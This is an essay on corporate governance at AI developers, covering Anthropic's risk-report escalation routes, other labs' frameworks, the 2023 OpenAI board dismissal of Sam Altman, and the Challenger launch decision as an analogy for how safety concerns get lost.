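Anthropic's procedure centres on its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, sets out the steps. Internal experts draft the report and ask colleagues to point out weak methods and missing evidence. The report and these comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans for development or release may proceed. Afterwards they send their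 decision, the report and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The best feature of this route is that directors and trustees receive the comments along with the report, so they can see what staff criticised. Dissent is much more likely to reach them this way than in a two-page summary. However, they normally receive the material only after the executives have decided.

The reporting schedule can also delay a concern, since Anthropic does not write a new risk report for every model. It must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, but the policy does not require it to show that analysis to the board before the launch. A concern that arises in the week before a release could therefore reach directors months later, through a risk report.

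A report that relies on comparisons with other developers needs approval from the board and the trust only if the comparison plays "a major role" in the decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps make that decision, is also responsible for interpreting the policy, and so would presumably judge whether the comparison's role was major.

The officer also approves development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, ensures that the policy has enough resources, proposes changes to it, and receives reports of noncompliance. An officer who approved a launch might therefore later receive a complaint that the launch violated the policy.

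Anthropic has partly dealt with this conflict. Staff may report a possible breach, anonymously or under their own names, to any of several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The company must investigate and document each report, protect the person who made it, and update the board every quarter, even on reports it could not substantiate. It must promptly send the board any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. The policy does not require Anthropic to send any of these reports to the trust, although the company must regularly brief the trustees on its risk reports.

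This channel covers only possible breaches of the policy, which now contains fewer firm requirements. Since version 3.0, many of the planned safeguards have been public goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. An employee who thinks the company is about to miss one of these goals may have a serious concern but no breach to report. In early 2026, Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally about potential violations, which may help in doubtful cases.

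Outside reviewers can give the board and the trust a view that does not depend on the executives' judgment. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, though METR was free to disclose that information had been removed. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed. Such a review is useful for checking the company's reasoning but far too slow for an urgent request.

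An external review is compulsory only if the risk report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. So on a strict reading, the company could have met the threshold without any current model triggering a compulsory review. The trustees can close this gap by requesting an external review, which they have been able to do since April 2026, and Anthropic needs their approval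 for its choice of reviewers.

### What other companies publish

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less about how a concern moves upwards. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, when a model reaches a warning level, the company draws up a response plan and sends it to internal councils for approval. One of these is the AGI Safety Council, led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg. The framework does not include a step for taking the concern to the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

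Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, leaves the final judgment to senior decision-makers but doesn't say which positions they hold. In its August 2025 framework, xAI planned to give each identified risk an owner within the company and promised to protect staff who told government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. A worried tester at xAI would at least know whom to approach first. None of the three documents makes clear whom to approach next if the first person does nothing. Since January 2026, California law has required all three companies to publish a description of their internal governance.

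In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fell into four groups: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded the relevant quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

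Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The median score for governance, which includes decision-making, audit and oversight by the board, was 20%. A company that copied the best governance practices in the group would have scored 75% in this area. The gap of 55 percentage points was the largest of the four areas, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could close much of it by borrowing from other industries. Companies can set a rule about which reports go to the board without the new science that analysing an AI model's risks may require.

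Scores for individual offices were also low. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and it received 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, each received 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

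These scores measure what companies have put in writing, which may be better or worse than what they do. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which created the benchmark, and another group might have weighted the criteria differently. The study predates Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, so those companies might score differently now. The study is still good evidence that outsiders, and perhaps many employees, cannot tell from the published rules where a concern will go.

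### How many concerns arrive

Suppose a serious concern must pass through four people: the tester's manager, the chair of the advisory group, the chief executive and the director who sets the committee's agenda. Each of them passes on 80% of such concerns, which sounds like a fairly good record. The chance that all four do so is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

So about 41% of serious concerns reach the committee, although everyone in the chain passes on at least 80% of those they receive. Removing one person from the chain would raise the share that arrives to 51%. If all four people stayed and each passed on 90%, it would rise to 66%.

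Suppose the company also adds a direct channel from the tester to the committee, and it works half the time. A concern is then lost only if both routes fail. If the routes are independent, the chance of this is 0.59 × 0.5, or about 0.30, so about 70% of concerns arrive. Adding an unreliable second channel therefore helps more than removing a level of management or persuading all four people to do noticeably better.

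The 70% figure holds only if the two channels fail for unrelated reasons, but they often fail together. An employee who fears a manager's reaction to a report may also fear the manager finding out about a complaint made directly to a director. In a small team, colleagues can often guess who wrote an anonymous report, because only two or three people ran the test. The director who receives the report may ask the chief executive whether it is right, and get the same answer that stopped the concern the first time. Both channels also work less well before a launch, when staff are tired, managers are impatient and directors have little time to read.

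Suppose the example changes so that half of all concerns arise in calm months, when the ordinary route delivers 72% of them and the direct channel 90%. The other half arise in the weeks before a major launch, when each channel delivers only 10%. The averages are still 41% and 50%, but the two channels together deliver 58% of concerns instead of 70%, and only 19% in the weeks before a launch. In the worst case, the direct channel delivers every concern that the ordinary route does, and the total is only 50%.

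A company can make the second channel more independent by changing who receives the concern, what evidence they see or when they see it. An outside reviewer such as METR can supply a separate judgment, but usually not in time. A quicker option is for the advisory group to send each recommendation to the board committee and the chief executive on the same day, much as OpenAI described in 2023. The committee would still depend on the company's own tests but would no longer have to wait for the executive who wants to launch.

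## What OpenAI's board was not told, and what happened when it acted

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because they no longer trusted what he told them. Within five days he was returning to the job, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were losing their seats. Several of the people involved have since testified under oath, so this is an unusually well-documented case of directors who relied on management for information and then tried to act without it.

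A nonprofit board controlled the whole company at the time. At the end of 2022 the board had nine members, three of whom worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors included Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

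### What the outside directors learned late

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She must have meant the outside directors, since the other three were running the company.

The board's not being told about ChatGPT sounds worse now than it would have then, because OpenAI regarded the product as a modest research preview. The underlying model had been open to software developers since March 2022, according to a remark by Andrew Mayne that a commenter quoted under *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The same commenter observed that the omission is hard to judge without knowing what the board usually discussed. Directors who met rarely and talked mainly about money might not expect to hear of a small product, but directors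 who had asked about upcoming products would have a real complaint. In *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) thought the omission was a serious failure of process but, taken alone, not a very important one.

The second gap concerned safety approvals. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review sufficiently capable models before either company first released them. Microsoft's published safety policies date the process to 2021. In December 2022, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, Altman assured OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved various features of the upcoming GPT-4 model. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the two most contentious features, one that let customers retrain the model for particular tasks and one that used it as a personal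 assistant. Keach Hagey reported similarly in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Altman had claimed approval for three features when only one had it.

This was the most serious gap for a board trying to oversee safety. Altman had made a definite statement to the directors about a safety review, and one of them checked it and found it was wrong. The documents could not show whether he had lied or been mistaken, but they did show that the board could not rely on his word alone.

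The directors heard of another problem by accident. The New Yorker reported that as McCauley left the December meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine there before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Altman had spent hours briefing the directors without mentioning this. When The New York Times reported the story in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman at first said the Indian tests had not used OpenAI's models. He later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early GPT-4 before the safety board gave its approval.

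The test probably endangered nobody. Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that the model did not present a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). She objected because she thought the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. Setting precedents is a good reason to care about a harmless breach, but a busy chief executive might leave one out of a briefing because it did no harm.

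Toner also said that Altman never told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which the company launched in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, although he constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Hagey reported that a director first heard about the arrangement at a dinner party in the summer of 2023. OpenAI says that Altman held the fund temporarily because this was the quickest way to set it up, and that he took no fees or profits from it. The company transferred control of the fund to someone else in 2024. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, directors who were relying on Altman's independence needed to know that he owned the fund.

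At a conference in May 2024, Altman said that he respected Toner but strongly disagreed with her recollection of events. Toner has conceded that he could always offer an innocuous explanation for any single incident, but her case rests on how many there were. A long series of incidents makes coincidence less likely, but it doesn't rule out a single innocent cause, such as a founder moving fast and giving his board little thought. Whether the cause was innocent matters a great deal to Altman's reputation but much less to oversight, because a board can't supervise safety with unreliable information either way.

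### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever was both an employee and a director, so he could reach the board without going through a manager, but he still waited. In sworn testimony from October 2025, which the forum LessWrong reproduced as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until most of the directors were no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. Three outside directors left during 2023 for various reasons, which cut the board from nine members to six. A majority then required four votes, which Sutskever and the three remaining outside directors had between them.

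Sutskever took his concerns to Toner and then to the other two outside directors. After some discussion, they asked him for screenshots, a request he thought most likely came from D'Angelo. He produced a 52-page memo, which opened by charging that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever told the outside directors that he thought dismissing Altman was appropriate. He also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman.

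He sent the main memo as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

Most of what Sutskever described in his testimony was about how Altman ran the company, and little of it concerned dangerous models. One section did deal with a safety procedure. It accused Altman of misrepresenting a lawyer's view on the Deployment Safety Board to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

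OpenAI's lawyer showed that Sutskever knew much of what was in the memo only at second hand, which was a serious weakness. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to the lawyer whose opinion was in question, or to several other people the memo named as witnesses. He wrote, for example, that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. He based this on Murati's account of a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, says that the firm did not fire Altman. According to Mowshowitz, Graham's account is that Altman held two leading positions and gave one up when asked to.

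The memo suggested that the directors talk to certain people, including two senior researchers, but Sutskever did not know whether anybody had. He said he had since learned that second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

The directors had some reason to hurry and to keep quiet. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. She says that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that year that he had been clumsy about trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board. If Altman had managed to replace her with an ally, the vote on his dismissal would have been tied at three to three. (Sutskever testified that he had found it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to write the article, and that at one point he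 had supported her removal himself.)

Still, secrecy left the main allegations largely unchecked. Outside lawyers could have questioned two or three of the witnesses in confidence. Every interview would have increased the chance that Altman found out, but the directors were about to dismiss the head of one of the world's best-known companies, and they needed to know which allegations in the 52 pages would stand up if challenged. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

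### Five days in November

The directors dismissed Altman on a video call at about noon on Friday 17 November. Microsoft, which had agreed to put roughly ten billion dollars into OpenAI, got almost no warning. In its announcement that day, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job. It gave no example. The directors named Murati interim chief executive. They removed Brockman as chair of the board but expected him to stay in his job and report to her. He resigned the same day, and three senior researchers left with him.

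Over the weekend the remaining executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, and that letting it be destroyed would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. That is a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, which was to benefit humanity, not to preserve a company. But it was a serious mistake to say so to people whose work and savings were tied up in the company.

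Sutskever also remembered a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea but found the other directors much more supportive. He did not know which side made the first approach. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

On Sunday Altman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate his return. The directors refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati, who had been trying to rehire him, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

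Microsoft then announced that it would give Altman and Brockman a new AI research group to run. On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had a job for everyone, and complained that the directors had produced no written evidence for their allegations despite many requests.

Sutskever signed the letter too. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. At the 2026 trial, he said he had changed sides to try to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

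Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, would lead a new board that included Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Fortune (2023) reported the next day that D'Angelo was the only director from the old board with a guaranteed seat. Toner and McCauley left, and a week later Altman confirmed that Sutskever would not be a director, according to Fortune (2023). Altman and Brockman stayed off the board for the time being, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened.

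### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, as Taylor explained in a note that OpenAI (2023) published on 8 December. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024:

- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the dismissal.
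- The board's announcement of 17 November had accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The directors had not acted because of safety or security problems with products, the speed of development, the company's finances, or anything OpenAI had told its investors, customers and partners.
- The directors had believed that the dismissal would ease problems within management, and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.
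- They had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The new board said it had full confidence in Altman and Brockman. It also set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, so that someone who knew of another breach like the one in India could report it without having to approach a director in person.

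Toner and McCauley were not persuaded, and in The Economist in May 2024 they defended the dismissal and argued that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine. They pointed out that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that their first step had been to commission an outside review. They said Toner and McCauley had given the reviewers "ample input", and that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. They had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. They also said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, and that the model behind it had already been available for more than eight months. D'Cruze (2024), in *OpenAI board defends CEO Sam Altman against allegations made by former members*, noted that Taylor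 and Summers also agreed that AI needs effective regulation.

Taylor and Summers's answer on ChatGPT is good. Their experience of Altman is weaker evidence, because a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal has strong reasons to be open with his new directors. They did not address the unapproved GPT-4 features or the Startup Fund in the passages of their reply that LessWrong readers reproduced.

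The two sides were partly addressing different questions about safety. WilmerHale found that worries about unsafe products had not prompted the dismissal, and Shear, whom the old board had appointed, also denied that a specific disagreement over safety was behind it. Early news reports linked the dismissal to a research project called Q*, but Toner did not list it among the board's reasons. She said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so that directors could not tell how well those processes worked. A director can hold that view without believing that any particular model is dangerous, so WilmerHale's finding may be correct as worded, and the dismissal may still have had a lot to do with safety oversight.

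The phrase "did not mandate removal" also leaves open whether the reviewers found any lies, because no rule obliges directors to dismiss a chief executive who has misled them. One reader of Mowshowitz's article inferred that they had found none, on the assumption that lying to a board would require dismissal. Conduct that does not mandate removal can still give a reasonable board cause to act, and WilmerHale accepted that this board had the discretion to do so.

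OpenAI never published a full report, which makes it hard to examine the matter further. According to The New Yorker, many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that directors who joined later had heard the findings orally, but a person involved disputed this. There is also reason for caution about the findings, because Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should have stayed out could have set off the same crisis again. Sutskever, however, testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he had been too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

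### What the Musk lawsuit added

Much of the sworn evidence exists because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company and Altman, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. The trial was poorly suited to settling whether OpenAI had been careful enough. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

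The witnesses confirmed the directors' main reason for acting. Toner testified by video that there had been no single cause, and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written his memo. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported his testimony that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. This makes the preparation sound longer and more deliberate than in his 2025 account, in which he had been considering a dismissal for a year and compiled the memo when directors asked for it.

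Murati testified that Altman had told her something untrue about legal clearance to skip the Deployment Safety Board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Altman rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

Most of these witnesses had something at stake. Toner was defending her own decision, and Murati now runs another AI company. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he believed that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His evidence against Altman ran against that financial interest, which makes his account of what he saw himself more credible, but not the parts he had only heard from Murati.

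The board's announcement of 17 November referred to "a deliberative review process". But according to Sutskever's sworn testimony and WilmerHale's findings, the process was much hastier, and the board neither conducted a full inquiry nor gave Altman a hearing.

Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The jury therefore did not rule on the merits of his complaint. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

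### Too little power, or a bad explanation?

The directors had all the legal power they needed. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director without notice or a formal meeting. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no stockholders who could vote the directors out. No court overturned the dismissal, and the directors were still legally in charge when they agreed to leave.

The board could not make anyone stay. OpenAI's value lay mostly in its researchers, who could resign, and in Microsoft's money and computers. The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale at risk. Once Microsoft offered everyone a job, employees had much less to lose by leaving, while staying under the old board might have cost them a lot of money.

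There is plenty of evidence that the board hurt its own chances by not explaining its decision. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the directors never told him why they had dismissed Altman, and he called the affair "amateur city", according to The American Bazaar (2026). He suspected jealousy or poor communication. He also said that he had feared a mass departure of employees, so his response depended partly on how they reacted, which in turn depended partly on what the board told them. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought the directors meant well but were wrong to dismiss Altman. Even if they had been right, he argued, they owed everyone affected a clear and convincing explanation (Mowshowitz discusses his view). Critics outside the company objected on principle. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* describes it as alarming that four people could make such a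 decision and explain it only in the vaguest terms.

The directors could have said more without exposing anyone who had confided in them. They had Toner's documents on the GPT-4 features, the missed review in India and Altman's ownership of the fund, none of which depended on Murati's screenshots. Employees might have answered that the Indian test hurt nobody and that Altman made no money from the fund. Some would have signed the letter anyway to protect their shares. But the directors didn't need to convince all 770. If a few hundred had been willing to wait for an investigation, the threat that OpenAI would be empty within days would have been much less believable, and Nadella would have had less reason to insist on a quick return.

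The directors' reasons for keeping quiet are still unclear. They may have been following legal advice or protecting the executives who had spoken to them. They may also have realised how much of the memo they could not yet prove, in which case their explanation was poor partly because their investigation was. They had prepared badly in other ways. Within two days, their chosen interim chief executive was trying to bring Altman back, and they had told their main investor almost nothing.

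The board's bad explanation was probably the more immediate cause of its defeat. It mattered so much because the board's power depended in practice on persuading people. It is much less certain that a good explanation would have been enough, since the directors would still have faced a popular chief executive, a pending share sale and a rich company willing to hire everyone.

The directors also had a respectable reason to give way. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have kept building the same kind of models at a company with no nonprofit board above it, and the directors would have had very little left to supervise. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, took their retreat as proof that they had wanted to keep the company alive all along. In return for leaving, they obtained an outside investigation and a board without Altman.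 He regained his seat on 8 March 2024, when OpenAI announced the results of the investigation.

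## The chief technology officer's position

Mira Murati supplied much of the evidence against Sam Altman while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer. Within days of his dismissal, she was working to bring him back. Some of her actions are hard to reconcile, but her job would have put anyone in a difficult position.

A chief technology officer judges whether a product is technically fit to launch, is responsible for delivering it on time, and answers to the chief executive. She usually understands a bad test result better than anyone else at the top of the company, which can lead her to favour a delay. But she has often promised the launch date herself, and a late model holds up the engineers she needs for the next one. The chief executive sets her pay and can dismiss her, so she may prefer to report a problem as something her team is fixing.

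At Larkfield, the invented company, the chief executive asked the chief technology officer only whether her engineers could finish the repair in less than six weeks. She answered as the person in charge of delivery, and nobody asked whether, as an engineer, she thought the company should launch without it.

Suppose a six-week delay would cost Larkfield $20 million, and launching without the repair carries a 1% chance of an attack costing $5 billion. The expected loss from launching is 0.01 × $5 billion, or $50 million, so the company should wait. But the technology chief will miss her target if she recommends waiting, and has a 99% chance of meeting it with no disaster if she doesn't. Her targets therefore give her a reason not to recommend a delay, though professional pride and fear of being blamed for an attack may still lead her to do so.

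### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering at Morton Thiokol, advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Before midnight, he and his fellow managers had recommended the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later questioned the main participants.

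Thiokol made the shuttle's solid-fuel booster rockets. Pairs of rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed the joints between the rocket sections against hot gas. NASA had known since 1982 that a failed seal could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after gas damaged a seal, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a formal restriction on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved launches did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

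On the afternoon of the 27th, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, feared that cold, hard rubber would move too slowly to close the gap. He compared it to trying to fill a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, asked his colleagues to involve Lund and treat the matter as an engineering decision.

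In a first call at 5:45 pm, Thiokol's engineers said they thought NASA should delay the launch. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle office, testified that he heard only questions that needed examining. His deputy heard a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, but Reinartz decided not to.

The main call began at 8:45 pm. The engineers explained that after the 53°F flight they had found jet-black grease between the two rings of a seal, which meant hot gas had got past the first ring. Someone objected that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the colder flight was much worse. When asked to put a number on his concern, he said he couldn't and that he had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber behaved. Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch below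 53°F.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Joe Kilminster, who managed the booster programme at Thiokol, also declined to recommend a launch. Mulloy argued that the data did not change NASA's reasons for thinking the seals would hold. Witnesses also remembered him asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He told the Commission that the remark had been taken out of context, and that he meant Thiokol wanted to introduce a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

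Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, but they muted the line for about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly showed the photographs of the soot again and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint, but both gave up when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his "management hat". Lund, Mason, Kilminster and a fourth manager then agreed to recommend the launch. According to Boisjoly, no engineer outside management ever spoke in favour of it.

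When the call resumed at about 11 pm, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Half an hour later, Mulloy discussed the weather with Aldrich because rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the used boosters. Mulloy did not mention the argument about the seals, which he considered settled at his own level.

At 5 am, Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard only that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had resolved it. He testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. The Commission concluded that the people who made the final decision would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

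### How the burden of proof moved

At an ordinary launch review, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready. Lund told the Commission that this time "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which he and his colleagues could not do. He did not realise until several days later that the burden of proof had reversed.

The reversal mattered because the evidence was inconclusive, as Thiokol's managers admitted when they came back on the line. The usual rule was to wait when the evidence about a part that could destroy the shuttle was inconclusive. That night the managers treated such evidence as a reason to go ahead, and nobody had announced a new rule or had to defend one.

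Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have met the new standard. Five of the seals they were worried about held on the fatal flight, so they could not have proved that cold seals always fail. A serious risk of failure was reason enough for concern, but it was not the proof the engineers were asked for.

Pressure from NASA does not fully explain Thiokol's reversal. Mason said Hardy's and Mulloy's comments had made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Lund and Mason remembered the managers' final discussion as calm and rational. The engineers had also presented their evidence badly. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* cites the statistician Edward Tufte's argument that showing the complete record of the seals might have changed the outcome. The Commission later counted signs of damage on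 all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Those figures would have been a much better answer to the objection about the 75°F flight, though they would not have proved that Challenger's seals would fail.

Mulloy also reasonably objected that the temperature limit might have grounded the shuttle for much of the winter. But consequences that large were a good reason to wake Aldrich.

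A chief technology officer at an AI company can face the same reversal. At Larkfield, the monitoring system missed one in five simulated attacks. If the chief executive asks whether this proves that a customer will cause serious harm, or whether the safeguards are sufficient, the honest answer to either question is no. The first answer is a reason to launch and the second is a reason to wait, so the company should decide which question to ask before it sees the test results.

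### Murati's complaints

Murati criticised Altman in writing more than a year before his dismissal. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document from September 2022 that Murati apparently shared with Altman. She complained of constant panic and changing priorities, and asked him to come to her directly when he was worried about a project. She also wrote that OpenAI's main goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman did not mind how the company reached it. She later testified that her criticism was "completely management related".

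She also privately told some directors that Altman's management had caused years of dysfunction, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, formally reported to her but bypassed her and went to Altman. When she complained to Altman, he reportedly brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she made clear that she did not intend to take her feedback to the board.

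Ilya Sutskever's memo to the outside directors also had a section on this, headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". But the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that he never spoke to Diane Yoon, who, according to the memo, had attended meetings between Murati and Altman. If the account is accurate, Altman was discouraging his technology chief from speaking to the people who supervised him.

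Accounts differ on whether Murati approached the board or directors approached her. Isaac (2024) reported that she took her concerns about Altman to the board in the weeks before his dismissal. Murati replied in a note to staff that directors had come to her, and that she had told them nothing Altman had not already heard. Helen Toner, one of those directors, testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the board had materially advanced its own concerns.

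The screenshots Murati supplied for the memo included her own written review of Altman and texts between Altman and Brockman. Sutskever thought she had probably seen the finished memo. The directors heard from two senior executives who seemed to support each other, but on many points Sutskever was repeating what Murati had told him. A director who treated them as independent witnesses on those points would have overestimated the strength of the evidence, even if Murati was honest.

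### The GPT-4 Turbo dispute

Murati's most important evidence about safety concerned the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's joint review body with Microsoft. She testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

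Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as general counsel, and found that he and Altman were saying different things. According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she made sure the model went through the review to be safe.

Murati's account conflicts with what Elon Musk's lawyers argued at the 2026 trial. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that one of them, Steven Molo, claimed Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Molo asked David Schizer, Musk's paid expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true, and Schizer said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But on Murati's account, the review did take place. Her testimony supports only the other part of Molo's claim, that Altman wrongly said the model didn't need one.

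OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, and whether Altman had supported or opposed that. Sutskever did not know. Altman defended his honesty in court, but he does not appear to have answered this allegation in public. It is unclear from Murati's evidence whether Altman made up the legal opinion or misunderstood something Kwon had said.

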